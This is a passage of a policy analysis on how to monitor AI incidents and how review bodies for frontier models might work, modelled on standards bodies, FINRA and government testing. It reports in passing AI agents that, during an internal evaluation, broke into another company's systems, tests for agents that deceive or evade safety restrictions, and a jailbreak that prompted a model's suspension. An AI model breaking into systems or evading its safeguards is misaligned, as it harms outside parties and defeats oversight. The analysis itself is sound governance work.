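5. Endemic and mitigated. Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated. Incidents are infrequent and mild, although the danger hasn't gone away.

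A type of incident can move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. The first two phases might call only for monitoring, while the third and fourth would justify an immediate investigation.

Abraham and colleagues identify the phase by correcting the counts for late reporting, dividing them by a measure of use, and adjusting for media attention where it distorts the record. They then use statistical models to look for lasting shifts. They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. This let them compare the 75 incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025 with figures close to the truth.

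The database's monthly counts since 2019 barely tracked the official collision counts, with a correlation of 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant match. The researchers also used each source to assign a phase to each month, and the two sources agreed 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The database showed no incidents in more than half of the months, although the official record has at least one collision in every month.

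Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving accounts for the incidents. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. But the incident count alone could not have settled whether they did, because it doesn't account for mileage.

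The authors conclude that experts should determine the phase, with the statistics as one input. They support this by reading the incident reports themselves and picking out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these dates, they say, match important shifts in the official data. This is a weak test, because the study convened no independent panel and the authors had access to the official data. They also concede that the changes they found were in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

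A second case study, on deepfakes, has no official record to check its results against. To estimate use, the researchers counted how many people had bookmarked popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The method's rules put the later period in phase five, endemic and mitigated. The researchers called it unmitigated instead, because they knew of no measure that had broadly reduced the problem. That seems sensible, but it shows how much the diagnosis depends on judgement.

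Abraham and colleagues propose that governments require standardised incident reports, due within 24 hours for the most severe cases and 15 days for the mildest, and give some legal protection to companies that disclose near misses. Reports might also record whether anyone had audited the system before release, so that a review body could check its past advice against what happened. To calculate incident rates, the body would also need usage figures, such as the number of conversations for a chatbot or the hours of unsupervised work for an agent. These figures are generally available only to developers and cloud companies.

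*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to propose an international organisation that would monitor for AI systems escaping human control. Its money would come from outside the industry, and no single government would be in charge. The organisation would start without the developers' cooperation, using public evidence such as conversations that users post online, and would work with the government AI institutes to reach confidential data. The paper acknowledges that public sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

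Monitoring of this kind suits harms that start small and recur, such as fraud or faulty advice. It is much less suited to the worst risks in developers' safety frameworks, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, because monitors would have nothing to count before the attack except perhaps near misses.

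## Standards bodies and industry self-regulation as models

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's control over the drug market, so several people in the industry have looked to arrangements that companies run themselves. Engineers from rival firms write common technical standards, usually with no power to enforce them. American stockbrokers pay for a private regulator that inspects and fines them and can put them out of business. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar regulator for AI. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a version without the government.

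### How a consensus standards body makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to information security. Its members are national standards organisations, one per country, which send experts to technical committees. Many of these experts work for companies, and others come from governments, universities and consumer groups. SC 42, a committee ISO shares with its electrical counterpart, the IEC, handles AI.

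| Stage | What happens | Typical vote or comment period |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National members vote on starting the project, and several must promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | None, but the writing can take a year |
| Committee draft | National members comment, and the group answers each comment | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO members may vote | 12 weeks |
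| Final draft | Members vote yes or no on the finished text | 8 weeks |

An ISO enquiry draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. If 30 participating members vote and no one else does, eight opponents can block a draft that the other 22 support. ISO doesn't require unanimity, but it expects the committee to try to resolve any sustained objection from an important group.

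The votes and comment periods alone add up to 40 weeks, and ISO allows three years for a normal project. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for its AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes some of the work still in progress. Gealy, of the non-profit SaferAI, is co-editing the European standard on AI risk management. He also edits an SC 42 document on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, and a project on the safety of AI models that has not yet reached the proposal stage.

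*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an analysis published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that existing international standards are often too abstract and were not written with the most advanced models in mind. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how a company should organise its AI risk management, but it does not specify how good at hacking a model may be before the company needs stronger safeguards.

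One remedy is to let committees settle the general requirements while another group keeps the tests current. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort meant to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. An AI review body could divide its work similarly. A consensus committee could maintain the list of what belongs in an evaluation record, which changes slowly, while another group updates the hacking tasks in a cyber evaluation, which change too quickly for a committee.

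The outcome of a consensus procedure also depends on who turns up to vote. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. The largest steel company later lost a competition-law case over this in the Supreme Court. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards writers in the United States, has a guideline that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards.

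Even a well-made standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or an insurer requires it.

### What gives FINRA its force

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading.

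FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every few years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and sworn testimony, and FINRA can bar people from the industry for refusing. It can also fine, suspend or expel firms. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time. Firms can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC publishes most of them for comment and must approve them before they take effect.

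Most of FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. If firms could leave, a broker facing a large fine would resign, and firms would soon quit to avoid difficult questions from examiners. The fines matter less, because the threat of expulsion would be enough to make most firms cooperate. The fees fund FINRA's work but give it no authority.

SEC approval makes it easier to justify giving a private body so much power. American courts are wary of private organisations that exercise public authority without supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision.

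FINRA's history also shows that a voluntary scheme can take decades to become compulsory. Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered the following year. Membership was voluntary, but brokers had a strong reason to join because members gave trade discounts only to one another. Congress did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

Even a regulator that firms are required to join can miss misconduct outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, but Madoff ran his enormous fraud through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to inspect.

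The popular analogy between FINRA and an AI review body is also fairly loose. FINRA polices how brokers behave and does not generally test financial products before they go on sale. A body with FINRA's funding and legal form that examined AI models before release would be doing a job closer to the FDA's.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, asks the United States to set up a "Standards Body" for the most capable models. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as DeepMind's chair, with plans to spend more time on policy.

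The proposal followed government restrictions on AI model releases in June. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI avoided a freeze by agreeing to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

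His scheme would work as follows:

1. The Standards Body chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on them that makes a model "Frontier-class". Models below the line, such as those of most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily gives the body its model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also tests whether the model, working as an agent, deceives people or tries to get around its safety restrictions. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help where national security is at stake.
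4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
5. Once the testing has proved "effective and robust", developers must pass it before they can deploy a frontier model in the United States.

The body would revise its tests about every three months at first and drop those that had become too easy. Developers would initially help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that no developer could train a model to pass them. It would also encourage developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

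Industry would provide most of the money, because Hassabis thinks only substantial funding would attract good technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. His essay says the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but doesn't give their share of the seats. Axios, which interviewed him, reports that he wants most of the board to be independent, with Turing Award winners and other experts serving alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

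The essay leaves gaps where the body would most need powers. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so during the voluntary phase a developer could hand over a model three days before release and still be taking part. Hassabis gives no pass mark and does not say who would decide that the testing had proved itself and should become compulsory. The developers and the body itself would be best placed to judge the testing, but the developers would have some reason to delay the decision and the body would have some reason to hurry it.

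Review before release would also come too late for some dangers. In July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. A check in the last month before launch could not have prevented that. As with FINRA and Madoff, the harm happened in a part of the business that the reviewer would not have covered.

Other AI executives welcomed the idea. Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted outside testing before release and a US-led body that could limit access to dangerous models, although Amodei would give a government agency the power to block them. Their agreement covered only the body's general shape,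 not the details that FINRA's history suggests will decide whether it works.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to set up the body. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* cites a Bloomberg report of 17 July that the White House was reviewing a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for a body similar to FINRA. The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in the Chinese account *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before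 the government became more involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun their discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after his call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

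As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government's tester, lacked the resources to do enough, but they had not worked out how the two organisations would divide the work.

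The group was also discussing possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Its list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of these people, so the list is a poor guide to who would serve.

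The Authority's existence remains unconfirmed. OpenAI has acknowledged the joint work, but the name, tasks and timetable come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. A news aggregator reported a launch in October, but that report deserves little weight without a charter or a statement from the companies. Stan notes that the enforcement powers had not been set out. So far, the Authority has FINRA's funding model but no known equivalent of FINRA's compulsory membership or supervision by the SEC.

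Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on evaluations, supports research and helps members exchange information about threats. It does not review its members' release decisions or punish them for bad ones. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. The Authority would be open to the same criticism if it could neither demand access to a model nor publish an unwelcome finding.

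The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard on a 3 December meeting, does not mention the Authority. If the Authority launches in 2027, these auditors will have started work before it can say who is qualified to do that work.

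### Who pays and who benefits

The usual objection to an industry-funded body is that it is paid by the companies it evaluates. The Council on Foreign Relations paper, two of whose authors are former chief AI officials at American government agencies, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bond paid an agency to rate it, and could try another agency if it expected a better rating there. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that later collapsed.

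FINRA's members also pay for their regulator, but they cannot switch to a rival. That difference matters more than the source of the money, because FINRA can disagree with its largest member without losing that member's fees. If three developers split the cost of a voluntary Authority equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving. The founders could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, or by giving the Authority an endowment that it keeps if they leave.

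The Council on Foreign Relations paper goes further and proposes dividing the work by funding. AI companies would not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". They would instead fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which runs common AI benchmarks. This is a sensible division, although whoever maintains the equipment would still have some influence over which tests are easy to run. A government or philanthropists would also have to pay for the rest, and Hassabis argues for industry money because scarce staff and computing power are expensive.

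Critics also suspect that the rules would protect the companies that wrote them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. He believes many safety concerns are sincere, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking money from investors while cheaper rivals catch up.

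Hassabis answers that anyone who builds a good enough model qualifies as a frontier developer, and that everyone below that threshold is exempt. The exemption protects companies while they stay small, but does less for a company approaching the threshold, which would have to meet requirements that its established competitors had helped to write. According to 李, Meta could be in that position, since the planners did not expect to include it or most open-source developers in the first round but might apply the standards to them later. The suspicion would be easier to answer if such companies had seats before the Authority set its first benchmark.

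BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. The signatories promised to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. Cohere is evidently willing to accept shared rules when governments and smaller developers take part, which suggests that Gomez's complaint is not just an excuse to avoid oversight.

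### Competition law

Rival companies that agree on rules may also break American competition law. Courts treat agreements among competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal almost automatically. They judge most other joint projects, including the writing of standards, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An AI standards body's work might fall into both categories. A shared test for biological risk looks like ordinary standards work, but an agreement to hold back new models for three months looks much more like a restriction on output. Hassabis's proposal would allow for a coordinated slowdown, and the common limits on development that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed raise the same difficulty.

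Amodei asked the government in September for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law with the Justice Department, responded within days. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the regulation would keep newcomers out. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had called competition among language-model developers "pretty ferocious" and said he worried more about chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). By October the administration was calling the companies'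 request "moat-digging", as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The best reply is that most of the work needs no exemption from competition law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Several competition-law experts made a similar point, citing an earlier official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information.

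Uncertainty about antitrust law may still deter companies from cooperating. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and later asked for comments on what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked for guidance that covers standards and safety testing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, noted that technology companies and former enforcers had also asked for guidance on AI collaborations. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Since these groups have little else in common with the safety-minded laboratories, written guidance on joint testing looks achievable, but an antitrust waiver that would let laboratories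 agree to slow down together looks much less likely.

Courts have often shielded financial self-regulators from competition suits because the SEC supervises their rules. A private Authority without federal oversight could not rely on that protection if it kept a competitor's model off the market. Its founders would be legally safer if it published test results and let each developer decide separately how to respond, but it would then lose much of its power to stop a release.

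### Developers who stay outside

A self-regulator also has little power over companies that do not want to join. Hassabis would apply his rules to every frontier model sold in the United States, whatever its country of origin, and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Congress could make the rules binding for models sold in the country and forbid American cloud companies to host an untested Chinese model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

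Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. Mozilla supports open-source software, so it has an interest in the gap appearing small, but even a gap twice as long would limit what the Authority could achieve alone. If the Authority persuaded its members to hold back a dangerous ability, the public might get that ability from another developer within a year. The delay could still be useful, because software companies could use it to fix the flaws such a model would find.

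Other governments may not accept American standards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes competing efforts by Japan, the European Union, the United States and the United Nations as a "cacophony". The National reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of the willing. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call when Canada announced it. An Authority founded by three American companies would have to persuade these governments that its tests were sound, which would be easier if foreign testers such as UK AISI could repeat them.

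### A checklist for the design

The Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that a body modelled on FINRA could work if its founders settle five questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. It also requires that different, separately funded organisations write the safety specifications, maintain the testing equipment and carry out the evaluations. The table applies this list to Hassabis's proposal and to the Authority as the press described it in September.

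| Requirement | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly industry money, with a majority-independent board | Three developers are founding it; board rules unknown |
| National security | Testing with federal agencies and National Laboratories; no rules for secret findings | Division of work with CAISI undecided |
| Legitimacy | Open-source seats on the board; international agreement hoped for later | No government oversight; Meta and most open-source developers outside at first |
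| Access and talent | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, compulsory later; industry money to attract staff | No known right to demand a model; a search for prominent leaders |
| Measurement | Tests revised about quarterly, with secret tests later | Undecided whether it will test at all |
| Separate functions | One body writes the tests and helps to run them | Sets standards and certifies auditors; may also test |

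Hassabis's proposal is strongest on measurement because it includes regular revisions and secret tests. But the Council on Foreign Relations piece also points out that results often omit a margin of error, and that a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. His essay addresses neither point, except by promising to deal with critical weaknesses after release.

Both plans are weakest on national security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, FINRA's examiners have never had to handle a finding that was itself a military secret. An AI body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, or have access to them, and would keep detailed notes on how to misuse them. Foreign intelligence services would want all of this material. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect it, the public would learn little from the body's reviews.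 The body could instead do most of its testing on the developers' premises and publish its conclusions while keeping the dangerous details secret.

The same paper warns that people won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. That is probably true, but a small body that took on all these subjects in its first year would handle most of them badly. It could start with the few dangers for which tests already exist and state plainly that its approval covers nothing else.

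Access should be settled first, because even independent experts with excellent tests can't evaluate a model they don't have. Congress took 44 years to require brokers to join FINRA or a similar body, but AI developers need not wait for legislation. They could sign contracts requiring them to give the Authority every frontier model a fixed number of days before release, including release to their own staff, and allowing the Authority to announce any failure to do so. A developer could still break such a contract or decline to renew it, but it could not do either unnoticed.

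## Deciding how far the advice binds

A review body that finds a serious problem in a model may be able to do no more than announce it, or it may be able to stop the release. Its founders have to settle this early, because the answer determines how many staff the body needs and how much protection developers should have against its mistakes. Five powers cover nearly everything that American officials, companies and think tanks proposed in 2026:

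1. Publish findings. The body reports what it found, and the developer does as it likes.
2. Require an answer. Whoever decides on the release must respond to the advice publicly.
3. Delay. The developer must wait for the review, but only until a fixed date.
4. Attach conditions. The developer may release the model only with certain safeguards, or only to certain customers.
5. Block. The developer may not release the model until the body, or an official it advises, agrees.

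The powers grow stronger down the list, but a body can have a strong one without the weaker ones. For example, a secret reviewer could delay a model's release for a month and never publish anything. The experts can also advise an official who holds the power, as they do at the FDA, rather than hold it themselves.

The table places eight American arrangements and proposals on this scale. CAISI's testing agreements, a June 2026 executive order and the White House accord of September rely on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Third Way, a centre-left think tank, each published a proposal that summer. The other two are bills, the FRONTIER Act in Congress and SB 813 in California.

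| Arrangement or proposal | Standing | Power over a release | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Operating, voluntary | None; even publication is in doubt | CAISI |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, with a secret framework | Delay of up to 30 days, and conditions, if the developer agrees | A group led by the National Security Agency |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise by six companies | None known | Auditors hired by the companies |
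| SB 813 | State bill, introduced in 2025 | None; certification helps the developer in court | Licensed private organisations |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Require an answer; delay until a deadline | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Block for a limited time in an emergency | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Proposal | Block a release or reverse it | A government agency |
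| Third Way's vetting | Proposal | Attach conditions; block | CAISI or licensed verifiers |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests the models that developers choose to submit and has no power to delay a release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million and notes that a developer can withdraw at any time. Days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. If so, CAISI lacks even the power to publish its findings, the weakest of the five powers.

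The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill drafted the same month, would give CAISI a firmer legal basis but hardly any more power. It would write the centre into law under a slightly different name, authorise $20 million a year for it, and close it after five years unless Congress renewed it. Agreements with developers would stay voluntary. The director could publish evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied. No government could use that information to regulate the developer. Developers are probably more open with an agency that can't turn their disclosures against them. But a reviewer who relied on a developer's data to conclude that a model was dangerous would need the developer's permission to explain why publicly.

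Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued at the start of June, has had more effect than its wording suggests. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As De Mooy notes, an executive order can't create such a requirement unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted.

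The framework was due in early August. On 4 August, Axios reported that the White House would not release it. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) writes that the White House is reportedly withholding the evaluation criteria, the names of the companies the framework covers or invites, and the identity of the "trusted partners" who may use a model early.

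De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they expect they would be worse off if they resisted. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners for two weeks, so the government obtained a delay and a condition that it had no legal power to impose. About 100 organisations have this kind of early access, and nobody has published the rules for choosing them. Early access is a commercial privilege as well as a security measure, because a company left off the list must compete with others that already have the better model.

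The White House accord leaves the checking to private parties. The external auditors are due by 31 December 2026, but the target date for the independent board committees is 31 January 2027, so a company without such a committee could have an auditor working for a month before any independent directors review compliance. Hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to follow the auditor's advice. The accord's main merit for now is that outsiders can easily check whether six companies appointed auditors and set up committees on time.

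### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, without any review procedure, the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide for 19 days. Another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traces the decision to talks between those officials and the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

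De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about any government review: what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets access in the meantime, how a developer can challenge the result, and what the public will learn. None had a published answer in June. According to Sexton, the order did not follow from a systematic evaluation or from a finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. Anthropic had no defined route to reinstatement, so it negotiated. When the government lifted the restrictions, it didn't explain the decision or say what had changed to make the model safe.

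As a result, the public could not judge either decision. If the jailbreak was serious, customers needed to know that someone had fixed it. If it wasn't, the government had switched off a product used around the world for no good reason. De Mooy adds that universities, banks and health systems build on these models, and that those using Anthropic's learned without warning that officials could shut down a critical supplier.

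The government's silence also raised suspicion about its motives. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company fell out with the Department of War, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and remained available. His evidence for the similarity is a comparison of the two models as coding agents, which doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had an equally dangerous jailbreak, so the charge of bias is unproven. But the administration had published no criteria or reasons, so it had nothing to cite in its defence.

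The government had some reason to act quickly. If a jailbreak really does give strangers a powerful hacking tool, every day of access matters, and a full hearing before the order would take too long. That justifies acting first and explaining soon afterwards, and in June the government could have explained within a few days.

### What the critics want published

De Mooy accepts that it can be reasonable for the government to review powerful models before release, but she wants the process to follow set rules. Officials should state publicly which kinds of ability trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one. Each review should have a time limit, after which the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Every review should end in one of five results: proceed,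 proceed with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law.

A developer that objects should receive the evidence and reasoning in writing, learn what would end the restriction, and be able to appeal to a different authority. The public should get prompt notice of any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. De Mooy also wants the reviewers to lose their authority if they repeatedly fail to report, unless Congress renews it.

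Londoño reaches a similar position, though he starts out more sceptical. He argues that evaluations are meant to give people a second opinion on the developer's claims, and that a secret evaluation can't do this because nobody outside knows who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. He concludes that such a framework is worse than none. This overstates the case a little, because even a secret review may find a flaw that the developer then fixes. But a secret review does nothing for public confidence, and a company can still advertise that it passed.

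Londoño would withhold the technical details and publish the rest. He accepts that publishing those details would help attackers. Developers could also train their models to pass any test they had seen in advance. De Mooy cites the export-control rules for encryption and computer hardware as a precedent. For decades these rules have stated public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified.

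This precedent is enough to justify publishing criteria, time limits and yearly figures, none of which would help anyone attack a computer network. It is less helpful when the government has to give reasons in a particular case. An honest explanation of the Fable 5 order would have had to describe the jailbreak at least roughly, at a time when other models might have had the same weakness. The government could give the full reasons immediately to the developer and whoever hears its appeal, but tell the public only the type of danger and the result until someone has fixed the flaw. Keeping the Fable 5 restriction itself secret would have been pointless because every customer noticed it.

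### A compulsory test that the developer can overrule

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June 2026, within a day or so of the executive order. Khan (2026) goes through it provision by provision in a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology.

Under the blueprint, Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal standing, money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what each model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

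The duty to answer is more useful than it may seem. Under its own proposal, OpenAI would have had to publish the government's findings on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities along with its reply, so outsiders could have seen where the company and the testers disagreed. Such a duty is a small burden and gives nobody a veto. Khan recognises the value of not having a single government censor between a company and the public.

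She objects that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". A developer that disagreed with CAISI could publish its disagreement and release the model anyway. Courts might hold it liable for severe harm later, but neither liability nor disclosure would undo a biological attack. The deadline also makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests funding CAISI in proportion to the number of models it must evaluate, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

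Much of the blueprint also depends on measurements that don't exist yet. It refers to "severe risk" without defining it, and there is no agreed test for loss of control or for AI that speeds up its own development. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not decided which incidents companies must report. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the missing methods with the developers. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise but wants it to publish the methods, have others validate them and keep the final say.

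She also questions why the blueprint relies so much on private assessors for its yearly audits and periodic technical reviews, when most would have to be created. There are about five leading developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

### Powers to block

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic published an accompanying policy framework. Khan describes their plan as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release. Two days later, the administration used a much cruder version of that power on Anthropic.

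The power to reverse a release decision matters because people keep discovering what a model can do after release, as the Fable 5 jailbreak illustrates. This power works only while the developer runs the model itself, because no agency can recall downloaded copies.

A regulator that can't do the technical work itself may end up approving a product on the company's word, even if it has the power to refuse. The Federal Aviation Administration had full authority to refuse Boeing's 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, before the agency grounded the model.

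Sexton wants compulsory vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release. A developer could not release a model that failed. Companies defending critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block a release would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. He says he does not aim to give the government a standing veto, which he thinks the White House already has in practice. A compulsory test that a model must pass still seems to be a veto, but his version would at least have rules.

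He offers two ways to run it. The first is to let CAISI decide, which would be simple and make it easier to use classified information. But this would concentrate power in the executive branch, which could misuse it, as he believes it did with Fable 5, and government agencies can be slow. The second is to license private assessors, known as independent verification organisations. They would be further from the White House, but developers would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting access to secrets.

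Either way, asking whether a general-purpose model is safe is open to AI Now's objection to certifying such models as safe. It would be easier to answer whether the model crosses a published threshold without adequate safeguards, and to defend that answer on appeal.

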